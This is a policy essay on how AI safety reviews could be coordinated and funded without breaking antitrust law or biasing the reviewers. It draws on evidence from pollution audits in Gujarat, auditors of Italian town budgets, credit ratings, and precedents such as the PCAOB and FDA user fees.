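The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and invoke arbitration, but a federal judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. But the suit can discourage cooperation long before a verdict, because executives now know that their praise for a rival's safety plan may appear in a complaint.

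### What a waiver would have to say

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start working on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

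Conversations need a waiver least. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies can generally share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking the law. An agreement to delay products needs one most, and it would also be the easiest to abuse. A waiver for both would have to settle several things:

- which companies may take part, and whether smaller and open-weight developers can join on the same terms;
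- what they may discuss, such as test results and security flaws, and what stays forbidden, such as prices, customers and product plans;
- whether they may agree to delay a release, on what evidence and for how long;
- which officials attend the meetings and keep the records;
- when the waiver expires;
- whether it stops private lawsuits.

The agencies can't provide the last of these by themselves. The Justice Department can tell companies in a *business review letter* that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Congress could protect companies more fully, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain agreements under government supervision. Courts have sometimes found such protection in other regulatory laws. In 1975 the Supreme Court shielded the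 New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. The planners of the Standards Authority gave up this possible defence when they dropped the government supervisor.

Most antitrust specialists who have commented don't think a new exemption is necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the most common answer was that Congress should leave the law alone and the agencies should offer guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. For a release body, the safest course under current law is probably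 to test each model against published criteria and let each developer choose its own launch date, which would support shared testing but not a joint pause.

### How far the replies go

Supporters of a central body have answers to several of these objections, and Hassabis included some of them in his plan.

Exempting models below a capability threshold would spare most startups from review with little loss of safety. It wouldn't help a challenger whose first competitive model crosses the threshold, the kind of company incumbents have most reason to fear. The exemption would also do little for startups if they needed a new review every time they trained an approved open-weight model further.

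Sliding fees would solve the simplest part of the cost problem. The Food and Drug Administration already waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, but the company still has to pay for clinical trials, which cost far more. An AI startup would still have to pay for engineers and secure facilities, and would lose weeks of sales. A release body could help more by running the tests at its own expense and giving small developers a firm deadline for the result.

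Reserving board seats for open-source developers would give them a voice, but the other members could still outvote them. Who fills the seats also matters, because Nvidia and Meta could both claim to speak for open models, and neither has the same interests as a startup or a university laboratory. Publishing the rules and the reasons for each decision would protect outsiders better than a seat, because it would help every excluded developer rather than only the one given the seat.

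The rules could apply to every model used in the American market, wherever it was made, which would answer the complaint that an American release body would punish only American companies. Moonshot might submit its next model if American businesses and cloud providers couldn't use it otherwise. But people in other countries could still download the weights, and criminals in the United States would ignore the rule, so defenders who obeyed it could lose access to a model that attackers still had.

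Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in stages, according to how well they have shown it to be safe. This rule is sensible for developers that accept it and less drastic than a ban, but it has no effect on a developer that publishes everything on the first day. None of these replies therefore resolves the objection about foreign weights. An American release body could delay the most dangerous models for as long as American developers stay ahead, but after that the public's safety would depend on agreements with other governments and on defences against models that no reviewer had approved.

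## Whether payment by the reviewed company biases the reviewer

Without a central body, developers would keep hiring their own reviewers. That may be tolerable if reviewers care more about their reputation than about keeping the client. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI by comparing paid and unpaid reviews of the same models, but economists have studied it in pollution audits, town budgets and credit ratings.

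### When leniency pays

Suppose a reviewer cares only about money and finds a fault that the developer would rather not see in the report. Leaving it out pays if:

future fees × rise in the chance of rehire > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

The future fees are those the reviewer could earn from this client. The rise in the chance of rehire is how much more likely the client is to rehire the reviewer after a lenient report than after a strict one. The loss if exposed includes fines, damages and the other clients who would leave.

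In a hypothetical case, a reviewer could earn $10 million from a developer in future years. It has a 90% chance of getting that work if it is lenient and a 50% chance if it is strict, so leniency is worth 40% of $10 million, or $4 million. If a lenient reviewer has a 5% chance of being caught and would then lose $30 million, the expected cost is $1.5 million. The net expected gain from leniency is therefore $2.5 million. Strictness would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught rose above about 13%, or the loss above $80 million.

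Under neutral assignment, which the Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends, the reviewer's chance of more work doesn't depend on what it reports, so even a small risk of exposure makes honesty the better choice. This fails if the developer can reward the reviewer in another way, such as by hiring its consulting arm.

The inequality leaves out the cost of doing the work and unintentional bias. A reviewer with a guaranteed fee can save money by skipping tests, no matter who assigned it, so somebody still has to check its work. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The threat of exposure does little to deter a reviewer that sincerely believes its own overly favorable report.

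### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The closest experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

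Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and, for the other 233, chosen at random, made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
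- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

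Near the end of the second year, they also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
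| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. This makes it unlikely that false reports fell simply because the experiment attracted more honest auditors.

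The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

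We can't tell from the experiment what assignment alone would have done, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately. Each change affects the inequality differently. Assignment removes the gain from pleasing the plant, and back-checks raise the chance of exposure. The higher fee covers the cost of real measurements and gives the auditor more to lose, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly.

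There are some hints that the other parts mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. After a recent back-check, auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. But it would be a mistake to expect an 80% fall in false reports from copying the assignment without the back-checks.

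### Random auditors in Italian towns

An Italian reform came closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the auditors of their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a list of accountants, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. The towns still paid the auditors, under national pay rules that the law didn't change.

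*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with those that switched later. After the switch, towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Property tax revenue rose by over 20%, apparently because towns got better at finding undeclared buildings.

Under the old system, a town could reappoint an auditor for one extra term, so first-term auditors had much more reason to please the mayor than second-term auditors did. Vannutelli found that the reform made a bigger difference where it replaced a first-term auditor, as the inequality predicts if the hope of rehire had been making auditors lenient. She treats this evidence as suggestive. Money wasn't the only influence, because the improvement came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited.

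In *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same law and found nearly the opposite effect on budgets. Reported surpluses fell after the switch, and more towns showed signs of financial distress. They think the new auditors forced towns to admit problems that the old ones had helped to hide. To test this, they looked at the first digits of the figures in town accounts, which tend to follow a known pattern unless someone has made the figures up. They found no change across Italy as a whole, but fewer signs of manipulation in the centre and south.

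Both studies conclude that random assignment made auditors more independent, one because the accounts got better and the other because they got worse. Their findings on surpluses can't both be right, although Vannutelli used a different measure that left out interest and money from other levels of government. I put more weight on the rise in property tax revenue and the first-term comparison than on either finding on surpluses. The Italian evidence makes it more likely that random assignment helps even without back-checks, but is far less clear than the evidence from Gujarat.

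### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrower (the issuer). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and needed the top rating, AAA, to sell most of them. A bank that arranged many of these deals could take its business to whichever agency treated it best.

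*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA. This alone doesn't show that the fees issuers paid caused the poor ratings, because many people who weren't paid by issuers also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

Efing and Hau (2014), in *Structured debt ratings*, provide better evidence of bias. They found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after accounting for the risk of each deal and lasting differences between issuers. The effect was largest for the most complex deals and during the credit boom. Complexity would make a generous rating harder to detect, and the boom increased the fees agencies could expect from future deals.

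A comparison within one agency gives a similar result. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the department that rated new collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt, with the department that monitored old ones. The rating department, which had different financial incentives, made more favourable assumptions. Had it followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA portion that failed the main criteria. Deals with more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

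Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) notes that several agencies now charge investors, partly because people blamed issuers' fees for the financial crisis. Charging investors may not remove every conflict, though, since a fund that already owns a bond can lose money when an agency downgrades it.

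Even when every agency is honest, an issuer can also get an inflated rating by asking several and hiring the most generous. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which is suggestive evidence of this practice.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* defends having issuers pay for ratings. It argues that banks issued so few new subprime securities after June 2007 that the rating agency S&P no longer had much business to win by keeping its old ratings high. If so, the fees can't explain slow downgrades after that date. But this argument doesn't explain why issuers with more business got better ratings during the boom.

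Heavy penalties haven't stopped credit rating agencies from favoring the companies that pay them. In 2015, S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a federal lawsuit over ratings it issued before the 2008 financial crisis. Yet *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies are still slower to downgrade a company when a downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, especially if the company is one of their most profitable clients. The settlement came about eight years after many of the ratings, and the people who had earned the fees might already have left.

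### Why agencies still choose their raters

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that a board should choose which agency gives a new structured security its first rating. The Senate approved the proposal by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. But the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the financial crisis, required the SEC to study the idea first.

The law then required the SEC to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to the text on FindLaw. It could also choose an alternative if it thought that would serve the public better. In 2011 the SEC asked for comments on whether a public or private utility, or a self-regulatory organisation, could do the assigning. In December 2012 its staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, on which the Commission expressed no view. According to Orrick,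 a law firm, the report considered three possibilities:

- a system for assigning agencies;
- changes to an existing rule that lets agencies the issuer hasn't hired see the information behind a deal, so that they can publish a rating of their own;
- other ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy.

The staff didn't choose between them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before a decision. They also recommended a meeting of supporters and critics, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. In 2014 the Commission adopted milder rules, which keep an agency's sales staff out of its rating decisions, and it never introduced assignment.

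The SEC doesn't appear to have formally rejected the idea, so there are no official reasons. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government had approved the assigned ratings. It would also have been hard to decide which agencies were accurate enough to deserve more work, since a good rating can be followed by a default through bad luck. But the simplest explanation is probably that the law's wording gave the SEC enough discretion to let the matter drop.

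The failure of Franken's proposal is therefore evidence about politics, not about whether assigning reviewers works. Italy's law took effect automatically each time an auditor's term ended, so no agency had to decide whether to adopt it. Even in Italy, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019. An AI clearinghouse would be more likely to adopt assignment if the statute creating it set a start date and didn't leave the decision to the clearinghouse.

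### Where reputation kept reviewers honest

In other cases, reviewers seem to have resisted pressure from the companies that paid them. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of the Federal Reserve studied about 2,000 changes in corporate bond ratings by Moody's and S&P in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003). If the agencies had delayed downgrading their best clients to please them, investors should have seen the downgrades coming and bond prices should have fallen well beforehand. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing clients.

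These were some of the same agencies that went on to give AAA ratings to bad mortgage securities, and issuers paid them in both cases. Differences between the two markets may explain the different results. Thousands of companies issued bonds, so no single client mattered much, and the agencies had rated such bonds for decades. Relatively few banks put together the mortgage securities, which were new and complicated. Herpfer and Maturana's results suggest that reputation doesn't fully protect corporate ratings either.

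An auditor that loses its reputation can lose business. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan, in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012), studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese audit firm that the regulator suspended in 2006 after it failed to stop a massive fraud at a cosmetics company. Around a quarter of its clients left. Lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan, so they were probably worried about the value of the firm's signature. Even in Gujarat, where most auditors were unreliable, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that those with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

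Competition can weaken a reviewer's incentive to protect its reputation by rating accurately. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of its two larger rivals became more generous and predicted defaults less accurately. An agency that expects to lose clients anyway gains less from a good reputation. This counts against proposals that rely on competing AI verifiers, at least where developers choose their own verifier.

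### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators are more vulnerable to the loss of a single client than the auditors in Gujarat were. A team there could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator with three of them as clients might lose a third of its income by offending one.

Evaluators also tend to be small, which limits what they can lose. If the reviewer in the invented example were worth only $12 million, it would go bankrupt before it lost $30 million. A 5% chance of exposure would then cost it $0.6 million at most, and honesty would pay only if that chance rose above a third. Staff who believe in the work may be honest anyway, and many AI evaluators chose the field because they worry about the risks, so I expect much less outright fabrication than in Gujarat. An evaluator under pressure is more likely to spend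 fewer days trying to make a model misbehave, or to describe a worrying result in milder words.

This kind of leniency is hard to expose. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, but AI evaluators have no agreed limits or measurement methods. Serious failures may also be rare. If, for example, one missed fault in 20 leads to visible harm, and investigators trace half of those cases back to the review, the chance that a given missed fault will be exposed is only 2.5%.

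However, AI evaluations are easier to check than pollution audits. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a back-check never measures exactly what the original audit did. An AI developer can preserve the exact version of the model that the evaluator tested, along with the settings and a record of every answer. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests and get similar results if the first report was honest. It could also try harder to bring out dangerous behaviour, which would show whether the first team had given up too early. These checks could make a misleading report much more likely to be exposed before a disaster, though they wouldn't reveal a danger that neither team had thought to test for.

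Of the three cases, credit ratings before 2008 most closely resemble frontier AI, because both involve a few large clients, complicated products and judgements about rare events. They give good reason to doubt that reputation will be enough. Gujarat offers the best evidence for a remedy, but that remedy included back-checks, and the regulator penalised the worst plants once the reports became honest. The Italian draw relied on a large supply of qualified people, with almost 14,000 new auditors joining the list after the reform, and AI has no comparable supply.

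Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI evaluators, who also need time to learn a developer's systems. But a longer assignment gives them more time to make friends at the company, and the Italian results suggest that this risk is real.

Assignment also wouldn't stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with better access to its models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

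## Whether pooled funding keeps the body independent

Kalkar and colleagues would replace that goodwill with a compulsory fee. Their November 2026 paper contains probably the most detailed funding plan for AI reviewers so far. Companies would pay the fee into a common fund instead of paying reviewers directly. But the fund would need money every year, and anyone able to cut that money could pressure all the reviewers at once.

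### A compulsory fund

Under this plan, a law would make companies pay in advance and let the fund take legal action against those that didn't. Each company's fee would depend on how much review its models were likely to need, based on factors such as how complex they are and how often they change. A sliding scale would keep the fee affordable for smaller companies.

One body would license the reviewers and check their work. A fund administrator, subordinate to that body but with its own governors, would collect the fees, assign the reviewers and pay them. Developers and reviewers would have no part in running it. A publicly accountable outside body would approve the budget and the fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

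The administrator would divide the money between five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the ordinary reviews.
- A protected reserve pays for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting models. Neither the companies nor the original reviewer could veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants covers grants for better tests, training and proficiency checks.
- Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings.
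- Administration and oversight covers security, appeals, audits and the assignment of work.

The reserve does the most to keep the body independent. If a reviewer finds something alarming in a model, a second team may need weeks to confirm it. Without a separate reserve, the administrator would have to pay for that work with money meant for the next company's review, and so would have a reason to let the matter drop.

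### How the fund would choose and pay reviewers

A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest would choose the reviewer for each job. Reviewers would bid by submitting test plans. The committee would check each plan's technical quality, security and staffing, then compare prices only among the plans that passed. If several qualified, it could rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to a reviewer with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

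The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the reviewer finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect, and submits the final assessment. The reviewer would have to use certified staff and follow its approved plan or justify any changes. Its pay would be the same whether the model did well or badly. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more failures, which would give reviewers a reason to exaggerate. The administrator would pay without seeing the findings, in case they affected its impartiality.

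Pooled funding removes most of the reward for pleasing a developer, but reviewers still want more work. Their chances of getting it would depend partly on how the licensing body had rated their earlier reviews, so they would have a reason to avoid methods it disliked. Paying reviewers to follow a plan could also discourage curiosity. A tester who notices a model behaving strangely may prefer to finish the agreed tests rather than explain why she abandoned them. The reserve could pay for someone else to investigate, but only if she reported what she saw.

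Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. Two of the researchers work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could gain from a well-funded market for reviews.

### Two voluntary funds

In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of what they invest in buildings and equipment for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays for a financial audit. A nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. It would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

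If contributions are tied to investment, the fund grows as AI development does. However, this arrangement favours developers that rent their computers, because the investment then appears in another company's accounts. A levy on total spending for computing power would be harder to avoid.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy on participating AI companies and large investors. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the fund would need at least five contributors. They would have to commit two years' funding before the body published its first judgement. The body would judge whether companies had given adequate answers to questions such as who can stop a release, rather than test models. But it would also administer a pooled fund for supervisors working inside the companies, so the same safeguards could apply to model reviews.

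Both funds start with companies that join voluntarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad to avoid an expensive stop. They would enlist investors, insurers and customers to discourage this, but expect that a law will eventually be necessary.

### What one departure would cost

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a review body needs $300 million a year and that OpenAI and Anthropic are its only contributors. They share the bill in proportion to their annual run rates, which means their current revenue projected over a full year. Axios put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion in late September 2026, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both relied on unnamed sources, and the dates differ, so the results are approximate:

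$300 million ÷ ($70 billion + $65 billion) = about 0.22% of revenue

OpenAI would pay about $156 million and Anthropic about $144 million. These sums are large for a review body but small enough for the companies that neither would be likely to leave just to save the fee.

The body would lose 52% of its income if OpenAI left and 48% if Anthropic left. The remaining company would then have to pay roughly twice as much, or the body would have to cut its work by about half. The staff would know this whenever they wrote a critical report, even if neither company had threatened to leave.

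With a reserve of two years' spending, or $600 million, in the bank, the body could keep working at full strength for almost four years after OpenAI left. If the companies had only promised the money, OpenAI might refuse to pay its share, and the body would have to sue for the money or do without it. The levy in *Who Can Say No?* requires two years of "funding committed", which could mean money already paid or money only promised.

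Under the 20% limit, the fund would lose at most $60 million a year if one contributor left. But with exactly five contributors, each would have to pay $60 million regardless of its size. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for OpenAI and 1.2% for a company that earns $5 billion. A strict limit protects the fund but makes the fee less fair. More contributors would ease the problem, which is one reason to include investors.

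### Four precedents

Other bodies have taken industry money in several different ways.

| Body | Who pays | Size | Who controls the money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and brokers, by law | $306 million fee for 2026 | The SEC approves the budget and fee each year | Audit quality appears to have improved, but its overseer cut its budget and replaced most of its board |
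| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug companies, by law | More than $1 billion a year in prescription drug fees | Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry | Faster approvals; disputed effects on safety |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by choice | $130 million at first, planned for six years | Trustees spend it, but Meta decides whether to add more | Rules against Meta on individual posts; can't control its policies |
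| Health Effects Institute | Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | On the order of $10 million a year | A board independent of both funders | Confirmed research that was inconvenient for industry |

The PCAOB and FDA receive compulsory fees, while the other two rely on their funders' continuing support.

### The audit regulator's fee

The PCAOB is the closest legal model for a compulsory AI fund. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) reported that commenters wanted a similar board for AI, and found the wider system of financial auditing "relatively effective". But the PCAOB fee pays only for overseeing auditors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that an AI fund would replace.

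Public companies owe $280.3 million of the PCAOB's 2026 fee, and brokers owe the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Thousands of businesses are legally required to pay the fee, so no single one can threaten the PCAOB's income.

The SEC can cut the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and the fee that funds it. In January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4%. It also cut the pay of the PCAOB's chair by 52% and that of the other board members by 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a 2026 SEC statement that the fee functions like "a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 positions over the year.

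The PCAOB (2025) had already approved the same $362.1 million budget in December, knowing that Atkins wanted reductions, so the SEC got these cuts without overruling anyone. The overseer's influence can therefore be hard to see from the formal decisions. The fee also fell by more than the budget did, which leaves the PCAOB to find about $56 million elsewhere, presumably from its reserve. A body that has to spend its reserve in ordinary years will have less left for a crisis.

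Industry funds the PCAOB, but the White House budget office still decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to it. The PCAOB therefore had to withhold 5.7% of its 2026 budget. It could use the money withheld in 2025, which made up for the loss, but lawmakers writing an AI statute would be wise to explicitly exempt the pooled fund from such cuts.

Enforcement also fell during this period. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, lost her job in July 2025. The budget cuts came later, so they can't explain the fall, and the change in leadership seems a more likely cause.

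### The dispute over the inspection results

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published remarkably good inspection results for the Big Four audit firms. Inspectors look for audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with such deficiencies:

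| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the firms improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates the odds that chance explains the overall fall in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. The fall could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors chose, since they select most of them by risk rather than at random.

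Kramer suspects the firms persuaded the PCAOB's board or the SEC to remove findings from the draft reports. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the new ones were dated between 21 May and 22 July, and EY's came last. A challenge to the findings could have caused that delay. The PCAOB's new chairman had spent forty years at EY, and Kramer asks whether he stayed out of decisions about his old firm. But Kramer admits his explanation is speculative, because the law keeps the drafts and any challenges secret.

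The timing suggests that most of EY's improvement came before the PCAOB's new chairman took office in February 2026. In Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the acting chair said the PCAOB was already certain that deficiency rates would fall again. By December 2025, people familiar with the inspections expected EY's rate to be 9% or lower, or at most about six of the 64 audits inspected. The published report found three deficient audits at EY, down from 18 the year before. If the December expectation was accurate, later intervention could explain only about three of the 15-audit drop.

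Inspections may still have been softer in the second half of 2025, after Williams left. The two smaller firms in the group also improved, with BDO's rate falling from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton's from 48% to 33%. Better audits or more lenient inspectors could explain this, but favouritism towards the Big Four alone fits less well.

EY attributes the results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also attributes them to real progress. According to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026), the PCAOB's staff reported in October that audits had continued to improve at a broad range of firms. However, the PCAOB's own report is weak evidence on whether the PCAOB has become too lenient.

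The public can't tell who is right. An AI fund could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing how many findings changed between draft and final reports, who asked for the changes, and why. It could do this without revealing dangerous technical details.

### Drug companies' fees

The FDA often took two years or longer to decide on a new drug before 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and they owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA promised to meet review deadlines. It now negotiates these commitments with the industry before each five-year renewal, and the current programme runs until September 2027.

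The reviews did become faster. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of FDA staff mattered more to the speedup than whether fees or taxes paid for them. This is good evidence that a pooled fund could speed up AI reviews by hiring more people, but it also suggests that public money could do the same.

The evidence on safety is more divided. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a higher share of drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons since the fees began, though the size of the increase depended on the years compared. In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs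 later withdrawn as unsafe at most at about 56,000 years.

These findings are compatible, because a faster review can help most patients and still miss more dangers. The balance may be different for AI, because sick patients can die while waiting for a drug, but people rarely die because a slightly better model is released a month later.

The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA analysts had disputed the data in an earlier version of this research. If the finding is right, examiners who are short of time tend to approve a drug without being sure it is safe.

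The industry helped negotiate the programme, which may also have affected how the fees could be spent. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. The protected reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would avoid this gap by paying for retests after release. The fee's renewal shouldn't depend on deadlines negotiated by developers, because developers lose money during every delay.

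### Meta's trust and the Health Effects Institute

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta funded the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust employs the board members, and Meta can't dismiss them. Kalkar and colleagues add that a separate set of trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early.

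These protections seem to have worked for individual decisions. The Board has often ruled against Meta, and in 2021 it criticised the company for withholding information about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. But Meta still controls its general policies. In January 2025 it announced major changes to its hate speech rules and fact-checking programme, which the Board later criticised as hasty.

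The initial $130 million came to about $22 million a year. Meta has had to add money since then, most recently in May 2026, so the Oversight Board's survival depends on the company it judges. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take back its money over a decision it dislikes, but it can give less in the future. An AI company could put the same pressure on a review body that relied on it for most of its money.

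The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the harm caused by air pollution. Its two funders, carmakers and the EPA, have largely opposite interests. Carmakers benefit if research finds little harm, while the EPA needs evidence to defend its pollution limits. One committee selects the studies and another judges the results, so the people who commission a study don't assess its quality.

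The best-known test of the Institute's independence came in the 1990s, when industry groups attacked two American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The Institute hired a team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. Carmakers would have wanted a different result, but they continued to fund the Institute. However, the Institute publishes research and cannot ban a car, so a bad result harmed its funders less than a failed review would harm an AI developer.

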